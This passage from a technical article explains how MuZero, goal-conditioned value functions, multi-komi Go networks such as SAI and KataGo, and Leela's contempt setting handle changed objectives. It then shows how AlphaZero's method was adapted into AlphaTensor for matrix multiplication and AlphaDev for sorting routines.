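|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on 10 tasks* | | | |
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| *Trained on 45 tasks* | | | |
| Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

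When MuZero was trained on 10 tasks, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on new tasks, and when it was trained on 45, the drop was almost 60. But the agent was not given the new tasks' reward functions to plan with, and had to learn by trial and error during fine-tuning what each task rewarded. The low scores therefore show how well the old behavior happened to fit the new tasks, not how well the search would have done with the correct rewards.

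Fine-tuning recovered most of the skill in a fifth of the original training time, and the pre-trained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from random weights. Anand and colleagues still call the transfer weak and give several possible reasons. The model was trained on data from the old tasks, so it may be inaccurate elsewhere. Its hidden states may emphasise features that matter only for the old rewards, which would make value-equivalent models a poor basis for new tasks. Or exploration may be the main obstacle, because the agent has to find the new reward before it can learn from it. Adding a reconstruction loss should preserve more information, but it made little difference before fine-tuning. The researchers found no consistent benefit from it afterwards either, so information missing from the hidden states was probably not the main problem in these tasks.

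In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) first trained MuZero without a task objective, using only a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They measured unfamiliarity by having the agent predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, because the prediction error is large for observations the agent has rarely seen. They then dropped the curiosity reward and fine-tuned the agent on a task.

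In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, the agent explored for 150 million steps and then had one million steps to learn the real reward. It reached an average reward of 12.7, compared with 8.5 for a MuZero agent trained from scratch for one million steps and 14.3 for human experts. A model-free learner that started with the exploring agent's knowledge reached only 5.0, perhaps because it could not use the part stored in the learned model.

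Walker and colleagues then tested which parts of the network carried the skill over by resetting them to random weights before fine-tuning. Resetting the learned model lowered performance, and resetting the policy prior lowered it further. Transferring the old reward and value predictions made no visible difference. This fits the idea that knowledge of how the environment works can serve many objectives, while value estimates are specific to one. The prior's contribution is harder to interpret, because a curious agent's prior favors varied useful behavior. A prior trained to win would be much narrower and could hinder an objective that conflicts with winning.

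The gains were smaller elsewhere. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm manipulates objects on a table, only the reward changed between the two stages. The exploring agent learned faster than one starting from scratch, mostly on the harder tasks, but ended up no better. In Meta-World, where the new tasks also involved unfamiliar objects, its small advantage lasted only for about the first 20 million frames.

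### The price of being able to switch goals

Beren Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortized optimization, argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that this kind of inflexibility normally results from making agents efficient. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that somebody could build a capable system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that one system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. His essay is only about the second.

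The three-part planner behind Wentworth's proposal has runtime orthogonality, because a programmer can swap its objective without changing the other parts. But planning everything from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, so designers amortize the planning into policies and value functions, which run quickly but depend on the reward they were trained on. A policy learned for one reward may do very badly on another. If the world model is also trained only on reward, it leaves out whatever that reward doesn't depend on, and the agent becomes even less flexible. To stay fully flexible, the agent would have to store any information that might matter for some possible goal and give up every shortcut that works for only some goals.

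Millidge concludes that systems trade off flexibility against efficiency to varying degrees, and that we should not expect full flexibility by default. On this view, AlphaZero is more flexible than MuZero because only its prior and value function are amortized, while MuZero also learns its model by training on its objective.

Some readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence and goals need not go together, so evidence about how hard it is to switch goals doesn't count against it. Millidge agreed that he needed another name for what he meant, and suggested "well factoredness". The objection does not affect his argument about how hard switching goals is.

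Another reader pointed to foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, which can pursue any goal that is plausible given that data. These models are also amortized, so amortization need not tie a network to one goal. It may still make a network less flexible outside the range of goals it trained on, but programmers can widen that range by training one network on many objectives and telling it which one applies.

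Millidge also calls his trade-off a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems). This is weaker support than it sounds, because the goals that people would give an agent in one environment have a lot in common, such as the same physics or the same rules of chess. Wentworth relied on this in his reply to Shah when he predicted that good heuristics depend mostly on the environment. Millidge says the important question is how steep the trade-off is at the level of capability that matters, but he doesn't measure it. Anand and colleagues' 10 million steps of fine-tuning are a rough estimate of how much extra training a robot arm needs to move to similar tasks.

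## What is gained by training on many objectives at once?

An agent trained on one objective loses much of its guidance when the objective changes. Programmers can avoid some of this loss by training the agent on a family of objectives in advance, in one of two ways. In conditioning, the network receives a description of the objective as an extra input, so its values and policy prior can vary with the objective. In outcome prediction, the network predicts the end of the game in more detail than a single value allows, such as the final score or the separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search then applies a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number and which a user can change without changing the network.

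### Value functions that take a goal as input

In 2015 Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value function approximators. These extend the ordinary value function V(s) to V(s, g), which covers any goal g in a family, where each goal has its own reward function. As *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the setup, each episode starts with a random state and a random goal, and the agent receives the goal together with the current state at every step. The training rule hardly changes. The value of taking action a in state s should match a one-step lookahead,

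Q(s, a, g) ≈ r_g(s, a) + γ · max_b Q(s′, b, g)

where r_g is the reward function for goal g, s′ is the next state and b runs over the actions available there.

*Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) summarises two network designs that Schaul and colleagues considered. One joins the state and goal into a single input, and the other processes them separately and then combines the results. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), treating the state and goal symmetrically works particularly well when goals are the same kind of thing as states, such as a target temperature for a chemical reactor.

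Straight-line distance in a maze is a handwritten function of the second type, because it takes the coordinates of two places and combines them. Shah had asked Wentworth where the heuristic for a new goal would come from. In a conditioned network, it comes from training on other goals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the resulting agents can handle combinations of actions and goals that they did not see in training.

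### Learning from goals reached by accident

Training on many goals is slow if the agent rarely reaches any of them. Suppose an agent on a large grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching a target square and 0 otherwise. If it aims for one corner and ends up somewhere else, the reward is 0 and it learns almost nothing from the episode. Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) also stores the episode as a successful attempt to reach the square where the agent ended up. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) points out that this creates a curriculum. Early on, the substituted goals are ones that random behavior can reach, and they move closer to the intended goals as the agent improves.

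According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), the method assumes that changing the goal doesn't change what the actions do, and that the programmer can compute the reward for the substituted goal. Hindsight replay also needs goals that the agent either achieves or doesn't, and a rule for determining which goal a given state achieves.

The first assumption fails in a two-player game because the opponent is part of the environment and responds to what the player is trying to do. Relabelling old chess games as attempts to keep pawns would therefore mislead the network, as would a pawn-counting value function trained on those games.

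Single-player tasks avoid this problem, and *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (2025) combines relabelling with AlphaZero for such tasks. The programmer chooses how many relabelled examples to store and whether they come only from the moves that the agent played or from a random part of the search tree. The tree holds many continuations that the agent considered but did not play, so a single search can supply many reached goals. However, AlphaZero also learns from move probabilities, which the search computed for the original goal and which may be poor targets for the substituted one.

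### Forty-one values for one Go position

In Go, the player with more points wins, and White gets a bonus called komi for moving second. Komi is 7.5 points under Chinese rules, 6.5 under Japanese rules, and 0.5 in handicap games, where the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before the game starts. Each komi is a slightly different objective. A program trained at 7.5 misjudges a game played at 6.5 if Black's lead before komi falls between the two. The program DeepZenGo lost such a game to the professional Mi Yuting in 2017.

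Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, replaced the single value output with 41, one for every komi from −12.5 to 27.5. They played each training game to the end and counted the points. If Black finished seven points ahead, the game was a win for Black at every komi below 7 and a loss at every komi above 7. In one position, the trained network gave Black a 68% chance of winning at a komi of 0.5 and 34% at 7.5.

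The extra outputs improved play even at the usual komi. With one second per move, the program won 60.4% of 500 games against a version with a single value output, a gain of about 73 Elo points. When the network also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board, the program won 67.6%, a gain of about 128 Elo. All versions learned from the same 30 million games. Wu and colleagues kept the margin of victory as well as the winner, so the network had more to learn from each game.

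The outputs also let the program play under an imaginary komi. A program that is far behind sees a win rate near zero for every move, so it has little reason to prefer one over another. Wu and colleagues had the program look for the komi at which its win rate would be between 45% and 55%, and play as if that were the real one. At the start of the game it makes about 97% of the adjustment, falling to half by move 162 and 13% by move 250. They tested this in handicap games against an early version of their program:

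| Handicap | Wins with the real komi | Wins with the adjusted komi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

Each figure comes from 250 games and has a margin of error of about four to six percentage points, so the gains with one and two stones could be due to chance. With only one value output, the network scored 73.2%, 53.2%, 30.8% and 10.4% under the same adjustment, no better than with the komi left alone. The tests stop at four stones because each stone is worth about seven points, and a larger handicap would go past the last output, at 27.5 points.

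The training games have the same weakness as hindsight replay in two-player games. Both players played to win at a komi of 7.5, so a player who was 20 points ahead gained nothing by extending the lead. The output for a komi of 20.5 therefore estimates how often such players happen to finish at least 21 points ahead, which may be very different from how often they could if they played for that margin.

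### SAI's win-rate curve

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, addressed this weakness in a program for the 9×9 board. Their network replaces the value with two numbers, α and β, which define a curve:

win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (α + k + x)))

Here α is the predicted lead on the board, k is the komi from the player's point of view, and β is larger when the margin is more certain. The variable x is a number of imaginary bonus points. A player who wants to win by more than ten points can set x to −10 and maximize the resulting win probability.

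Suppose β is 0.5 and the player leads by ten points after komi. A careless move that loses two points lowers the win probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, a drop that a search could easily overlook. With x = −10, the same move lowers it from 50% to 27%.

To train the curve, SAI sometimes restarts a game from a position where one player is well ahead, and changes the komi to make the game even again. Both players then have to compete for points, so the result shows what they can do when those points matter. In earlier experiments on a 7×7 board, the estimates of α and β were inaccurate without these extra games.

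When SAI plays, a user sets two parameters that control how far its evaluation moves from the real komi towards one that would make the game even. Morandin and colleagues tested this with three strong networks, playing 400 games per setting with 1,000 simulations per move. The table shows the networks' results as White, with margins averaged over the games they won.

| Komi used to evaluate positions | Against an equal network: wins and margin | Against a much weaker network: wins and margin |
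|---|---|---|
| Real komi | 69.2%, 8.9 points | 97.2%, 7.5 points |
| Average from real to halfway to even | 61.8%, 11.4 points | 96.8%, 12.3 points |
| Komi that makes the game even | 43.8%, 15.5 points | 80.8%, 31.2 points |
| Average from halfway to even, only when ahead | 52.5%, 22.2 points | 90.7%, 36.2 points |

SAI can win by four times its usual margin against a weak opponent, but it then loses about one game in five. When SAI played Black against an equal network, the third setting cut its wins from 30% to under 1%. Black is at a slight disadvantage on this board because of the 7.5 komi, and a program that is behind but evaluates the position as even has no reason to take the risks it needs to win. Using the setting only when SAI was ahead prevented most of this drop in wins.

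Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with Leela Zero, which learned only from wins and losses. Against the same weak network, Leela Zero won all 200 of its games and SAI won 194. But when two strong amateurs scored 20 games from each set, Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0.

With the ordinary win-maximising setting, SAI beat the professional Hayashi Kozo in all three games. It then played Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, with a penalty that grew by two points after each SAI win. SAI won with penalties of zero, two and four points, lost once with six, then won with six.

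### KataGo's score term

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) explains why using the final margin as the reward, to make a program win by more, leads to weak play. The search averages its leaf scores, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a nearly certain narrow one. For example, a move that wins by 60 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10 averages +11 points, far more than a certain win by half a point.

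KataGo limits how much the margin can matter. As David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, its network predicts the final margin as well as the chance of winning, and its search maximizes the average of

u(x) = ±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, b is the width of the board and c is a weight, which Wu set to 0.4 for most of the training run. The arctangent flattens in both directions, so this term stays between −c and +c, and the program gains little by pursuing a very large margin.

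In the earlier example from Go, the program preferred a move that wins by a single point 98% of the time to one that wins by twenty points 90% of the time. Suppose the first loses by one point when it fails and the second by ten, and that the predicted margin x₀ is ten points on a 19×19 board:

| | Wins by 1 point, 98% | Wins by 20 points, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Win–loss term | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Score term, c = 0.4 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
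| Total | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With the score term the program chooses the second move instead and gives up eight percentage points of its chance of winning. The choice changes when c is above about 0.31. (KataGo approximates the score term by treating the margin as normally distributed, so its own numbers would differ a little.)

Wu also used the score term in self-play, so KataGo's prior and value function were trained on games played partly for margin. His experiments don't vary c by itself, so they don't show how many wins KataGo gives up by playing for margin. Predicting more about the outcome did speed up training. When Wu removed the score and ownership predictions from a two-day run, the final network was 190 Elo points weaker. It had needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach that strength.

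### Rules, komi and handicaps as inputs

KataGo's network is also conditioned on the komi, the rule on repeated positions and whether a player may capture their own stones. Wu randomized these during self-play, along with the board size, which ranged from 9×9 to 19×19. Most games had a komi between 4 and 10, but 5% drew it from a range of about −23 to 37. Another 5% gave Black up to three free moves. A user can therefore change the rules, komi or board size without retraining. This flexibility seems to require little extra training. According to KataGo's documentation, training on mixed board sizes was at least as fast in its early stages as training on 19×19 alone, probably because knowledge transfers between sizes.

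Ordinary self-play pairs two equal players, so it is poor preparation for handicap games, in which the stronger player does best by complicating the game and waiting for mistakes. *KataGo new run*, a post on a Go forum, describes giving one side more simulations than the other in some training games, with an input to the network that indicates which side it is playing. The stronger side learns to make the game messy, and the weaker side learns to keep it simple. A user who gives a handicap can then select the stronger side's style. The post reports a clear change in style, since the program no longer opens high-handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, but it presents greater effectiveness only as a hope.

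The search must also apply such a setting consistently, because values in the same tree are only comparable if they refer to the same objective. KataGo's release notes *Major PDA/pondering bugfixes, fixed pondering limits* describe a bug that appeared when a user turned on this setting and let the program think during the opponent's turn. The search could then combine values with different signs, which greatly weakened its play.

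### Leela's draws and contempt

In chess, the outcome that matters is usually the draw. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), Leela's network has predicted the chances of a win, draw and loss since February 2019, and the number of moves left since April 2020. In an example from Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), the three chances are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%. The usual value is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, which is 0.395 − 0.281, or about 0.11. For a player who must win, a draw is as bad as a loss, so the value is 0.395 − 0.605, or −0.21.

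These probabilities describe a game between two players of equal strength, and Leela's contempt setting adjusts them for an opponent of a different strength. Sadler's *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* gives the example of playing White against someone rated 400 Elo points lower, where Leela looks for sharper openings that improve White's winning chances. A user can also choose whether the displayed evaluation reflects the specific pairing or stays objective while Leela chooses more aggressive moves.

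Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) recommends at least 10,000 simulations, so that the search does not just return the usual moves. This is probably because contempt changes the values but not the policy prior, and a short search stays close to the prior. The guide treats contempt values above 250 as extreme and suggests changing another setting when using them.

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, are a more extreme case. Leela Chess Zero's blog announced a ten-game match for 30 March 2024 in which Leela would play the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights. Starting a knight down usually loses against an equal opponent, so ordinary values would differ little between moves. A setting that accounts for the opponent's likely mistakes can restore the difference.

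### The limits of the family

Outcome prediction lets a user change the utility u, but not the predicted probabilities p. The search maximizes

Σ_o p(o | s) · u(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes and s is the position. This works well only if the network predicts the thing that the user cares about. Leela's outputs cover the result and the length of the game, so no utility on them can express "finish with as many pawns as possible".

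Leela's probabilities also come from players who pursued the training objectives, so reversing its utility to score a loss as +1 would go wrong in the same way as negating AlphaZero's value function. The komi experiments suggest how to reduce this error. SAI predicts margins accurately because its training includes games in which the margin decides the winner. To get accurate predictions for players trying to lose, the developers would have to train on that objective, using self-play in which players try to lose.

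Conditioning has similar limits. No komi describes a game in which the player who captures the most stones wins, so KataGo's inputs cannot express that objective. Its inputs can represent a komi of 100, but the network has seen nothing close to that in training, and its output could be badly wrong. Networks sometimes work beyond the range they trained on. According to KataGo's documentation, its 2020 network, trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, plays at a high level on boards with 20 to more than 30 lines a side. But larger boards keep the same local tactics and objective, so this is weak evidence about new objectives. Staying within the training range doesn't guarantee good play either. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo loses to their adversary under rules it trained on.

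Millidge expected a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, yet predicting 41 komi values or the final score made the Go programs stronger at ordinary Go. These objectives are similar, because most moves that help to win by 20 points also help to win by one, so the examples don't show that flexibility always comes with little loss of efficiency. An agent trained on objectives that call for opposite moves could reuse less of what it learned for one on the others, and might need a larger network or many more games. For any objective outside the family used in training, a programmer has the same options as for AlphaZero.

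## How was AlphaZero's training method turned to matrix multiplication and sorting?

When an objective lies outside the family an agent trained on, developers can train a new agent. DeepMind did this with AlphaZero's method, training AlphaTensor to find ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and AlphaDev to find faster ways to sort short lists. Both systems reuse AlphaZero's search and its way of learning from finished games. But researchers first had to recast each problem as a game, and each network learned its game from scratch.

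### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B, the ordinary method computes each of the four entries of the result C as a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. That takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
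- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of C are then c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30, so C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), the same as the ordinary method gives.

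Strassen's method needs more additions, but this matters little for large matrices, because the entries can be blocks of numbers and adding two large blocks takes far less work than multiplying them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven instead of eight. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the method needs 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

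### A multiplication algorithm as a sum of grids

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, used the fact that every matrix multiplication method of this kind corresponds to a way of splitting up a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. For 2×2 matrices the grid is 4×4×4, with one axis each for the entries of A, B and C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry belongs in the sum for its C entry, and 0 otherwise. The grid has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method.

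Three lists of numbers describe a single multiplication step. The list u gives the weight of each entry of A in the first factor, v does the same for B, and w gives the weight of the product in each entry of C. For Strassen's m₂, with the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists are

u = (0, 0, 1, 1), v = (1, 0, 0, 0), w = (0, 0, 1, −1)

because the method adds m₂ to c₂₁ and subtracts it from c₂₂. Multiplying every number in u by every number in v and every number in w fills another 4×4×4 grid, written u ⊗ v ⊗ w. If R of these grids add up to the original tensor,

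T = Σ_r u⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ʳ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ʳ⁾

then the R steps make a correct algorithm with R multiplications. The smallest possible R is called the rank of the tensor.

Mathematicians have had efficient ways to find the rank of an ordinary matrix for over two centuries. Finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, so probably no method solves every case efficiently. Even for 3×3 matrices, nobody knew the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two of them when Fawzi and colleagues wrote. The best known method, which Julian Laderman published in 1976, takes 23.

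### The rules of TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for a decomposition into a single-player game called TensorGame. The game starts with the tensor for the chosen matrix size. On each move the player picks u, v and w, and the game subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the tensor. The player wins by reaching a tensor of zeros. The moves played then form a correct algorithm, so the reward cannot favor an incorrect one.

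The reward is −1 for each move, so a shorter game scores higher. Strassen's algorithm scores −7 and the ordinary one −8. The game stops after 125 moves. If the tensor is not zero by then, the player gets an extra penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor. The program computes this bound by slicing the tensor into matrices and adding up their ranks.

Strassen's algorithm shows why the game is hard. The table lists its moves in order, from m₁ to m₇, and gives the bound computed from one slice for each entry of C.

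| Moves made | Non-zero cells left | Upper bound on moves still needed | Moves made plus bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Strassen's first move makes the tensor messier, and after five moves it has as many non-zero cells as at the start. A player who judged positions by either of these measures would reject the first move and end up with the ordinary method, which removes one cell at a time. The value function has to learn that some messy tensors are close to finished. The table also shows that the penalty is fair, because stopping after five moves would have scored −5 − 2 = −7, the same as finishing.

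The other difficulty is the number of possible moves. Fawzi and colleagues limited the numbers in u, v and w to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For 4×4 matrices the three lists have 48 numbers in total, so there are 5⁴⁸, or about 10³³, ways to fill them in, compared with at most a few hundred possible moves per turn in Go.

### What DeepMind added to AlphaZero

AlphaTensor keeps AlphaZero's network with its two outputs, the tree search guided by PUCT, and training on finished games. After an early phase with 200 simulations per move, it uses 800, as AlphaZero did. The additions deal with the size of the game and the shape of its positions:

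- A new network. It is a transformer that works on three flat projections of the tensor. Its design ignores the order of rows and columns, because reordering them doesn't change the rank.
- Sampled moves. The network writes out a move piece by piece and proposes 32 candidates at each new position, and the search considers only these. The method is the one behind Sampled MuZero.
- Synthetic examples. Splitting a tensor is hard, but building one from known pieces is easy. The researchers generated 5 million random sets of moves, added up each set to get a tensor, and trained the network to recover the moves.
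- Changes of basis. The same multiplication problem can be written in different coordinates. The tensor then looks different, but its rank is the same and any solution converts back. AlphaTensor played in 100,000 random bases as well as the original one, and a good solution in any of them was enough.
- An optimistic value. The network predicts a range of possible scores instead of one average, and the search uses the mean of the top quarter. In chess a move that usually fails is bad, but here a single excellent game out of thousands is all that anyone needs.

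Fawzi and colleagues tested most of these additions by repeating the search for 4×4 matrix multiplication algorithms in ordinary arithmetic, removing one component each time.

| Version | Multiplications in the best algorithm found |
|---|---|
| Without synthetic examples | 64 |
| Without self-play (synthetic examples only) | 60 |
| Without changes of basis | 58 |
| Without random reordering and sign changes of the input | 53 |
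| Without extra training on the best games | 52 |
| With a different form of value prediction | 52 |
| Complete AlphaTensor | 49 |

AlphaTensor needed AlphaZero's loop, but the loop alone was far from sufficient. Without synthetic examples, AlphaTensor did no better than the ordinary method's 64 multiplications, even though it had the search, self-play and every other addition. With synthetic examples alone, it also fell far short. The last two ablations differ from the full version by only three multiplications, which may partly reflect chance, but the losses from the first three are large.

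### The algorithms AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is an algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. It uses 47 multiplications, while two levels of Strassen's method take 49. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had improved on Strassen for this case in 50 years. Applied recursively to N×N matrices, the algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to about N^2.778, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's.

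The improvement does not carry over to ordinary arithmetic. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert their 47-step algorithms by giving each 1 a plus or minus sign, but used a logic solver to prove that no choice of signs works. This doesn't rule out other 47-step algorithms. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 steps, although it found over 14,000 algorithms of that length that are not equivalent to his. Shmuel Winograd had already found a method with 48 multiplications, but it assumes that xy = yx. This assumption fails when x and y are blocks, so the method cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

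AlphaTensor did find better algorithms for several other sizes in ordinary arithmetic. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, it cut the number of multiplications from 80 to 76. Combining its algorithms for small sizes into larger ones improved more than 70 records for matrix dimensions up to 12. For example, a 5×8 matrix times an 8×10 matrix took 287 multiplications instead of 291.

People contributed to some of these discoveries after the search had finished. AlphaTensor found short algorithms for multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when its rows and columns swap places), but only for sizes three to six. The researchers noticed a pattern in these algorithms, extended it to a method for any size n and proved the method correct. It needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as the best earlier method for large n.

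One network handled every matrix size up to 5×5 within a given arithmetic, because the target tensor is the starting position. The network's input is what remains to be cleared, so its estimates apply to any target. Training on several targets also helped. In arithmetic modulo 2, an agent trained on all sizes found the 47-step algorithm for 4×4 matrices, while one trained only on that size got no lower than 49 steps. Fawzi and colleagues traced this to two smaller problems, 3×3 times 3×4 and 3×4 times 4×4. A new agent that started with solutions to both quickly found a 47-step algorithm again, but an agent with solutions to only one did not.

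### Rewarding speed on a particular chip

A computer's running time depends on more than the number of multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues therefore changed AlphaTensor's reward so that it also measured speed. This is the closest thing in the AlphaZero line to a direct test of a new objective in the same game. When a game ended with a correct algorithm, the program compiled it, timed it on the target chip and added a bonus of

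5 × (time of Strassen's method / time of the new algorithm − 0.8)

An algorithm exactly as fast as two levels of Strassen's method got a bonus of 1, and one 10% faster got 1.5. Saving one multiplication added 1 point, the same as 20 percentage points of speed, so the reward still mostly favored short games. The bonus applied only late in training, since early algorithms were too long to be worth timing.

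The researchers kept the rules of the game but changed the agent. The old network's input was the remaining tensor and the last few moves, which was enough to estimate how many more moves a game needed. Running time depends on the whole algorithm, so they added every earlier move to the input. They also added a second value output for the speed bonus and a third output that predicts the bonus itself, because timing an algorithm inside the search would have been far too slow. As in MuZero, the search used predicted rewards.

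In early tests, the estimated speedup of a single algorithm over Strassen's varied from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the graphics processor automatically changed its clock speed. The researchers solved this by timing Strassen's method right before or after each new algorithm and by checking the most promising ones on up to 17 servers.

AlphaTensor was trained in this way for an Nvidia V100 GPU and a Google TPU. On both chips it found algorithms that multiply 8,192×8,192 matrices faster than Strassen's method, although they use the same number of multiplications and more additions. They are faster because the compiler can merge their operations more efficiently. The table shows the gains on the TPU over the standard method.

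| Matrix size | Two levels of Strassen's method | Algorithm tuned for size 8,192 | Algorithm tuned for size 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Each algorithm beat the other at the size it was tuned for, and both beat Strassen's method at every size. An algorithm tuned for one chip did worse on the other. The agent had no prior information about either chip, so these differences come entirely from the timing reward.

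### Matrix multiplication records since 2022

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a computer program to improve its score, has since taken some of the records in ordinary arithmetic. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that it searches for better programs for splitting tensors, while AlphaTensor searches for the pieces directly. In one case, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimization method from gradient descent to a related method that converges faster.

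AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications for 38 of 54 matrix sizes, improved it for 14, and did worse on two. For example, it cut the number from 33 to 32 for a 2×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix, and from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found an algorithm with 48 multiplications that also works on blocks, so it beats the 49 of Strassen and AlphaTensor. AlphaTensor's algorithm with 47 multiplications is for arithmetic modulo 2, which is a different problem.

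The lowest known number of multiplications for 3×3 matrices is still 23, which Laderman found and AlphaTensor rediscovered. *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025) keeps the 23 multiplications but uses fewer additions. AlphaTensor's basic reward gives no credit for reducing additions, so a search for this kind of improvement needs a different reward.

AlphaEvolve has also helped with a question that AlphaTensor did not address, how fast the work of multiplication grows for extremely large matrices. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers used it to rewrite an optimization program that people had written. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and was scored by the bound it produced on the growth rate. The method does not lead directly to practical algorithms,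 because the techniques behind such bounds only save work on astronomically large matrices. But the researchers could change the objective with less effort, by supplying a program and a new score instead of training a new game-playing network.

### Writing a sorting program one instruction at a time

AlphaDev applies AlphaZero's method to short sorting programs. Standard libraries sort long lists by repeatedly splitting them and then calling small routines for lists of three, four or five elements. A tiny saving in one of these routines adds up because computers run them so often.

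In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) had the agent write sorting routines in assembly language, where each instruction does one small operation, such as copying a value or comparing two. Each move in their AssemblyGame adds one instruction to the program. The state is the program so far plus the contents of the processor's registers and memory after running it on a set of inputs. One part of the network processes the program with a transformer, and another processes the register and memory contents.

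The reward has two parts. The first measures correctness by running the program on test lists and comparing its output with the sorted lists. The second measures speed, either by penalizing each extra instruction or by timing the program. One wrong instruction can break an otherwise correct program, which makes it hard to learn from partial success.

Instruction count is a good substitute for running time in some tasks and a poor one in others. Mankowitz and colleagues measured the correlation between the two in correct sorting programs. For routines that sort a fixed number of elements, it was between 0.98 and 1.00. A routine for lists of up to five elements needs branches, where the program jumps to different instructions depending on the length of the list. For that routine the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to run faster. Rewarding an agent for short programs there would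 have worked against the goal of finding fast ones.

For routines with branches, the researchers therefore trained AlphaDev on measured running time. They gave the network two value outputs, one for correctness and one for speed, which worked much better than a single output. The search used the speed output's predictions instead of timing programs, and overall AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

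### The routines AlphaDev found

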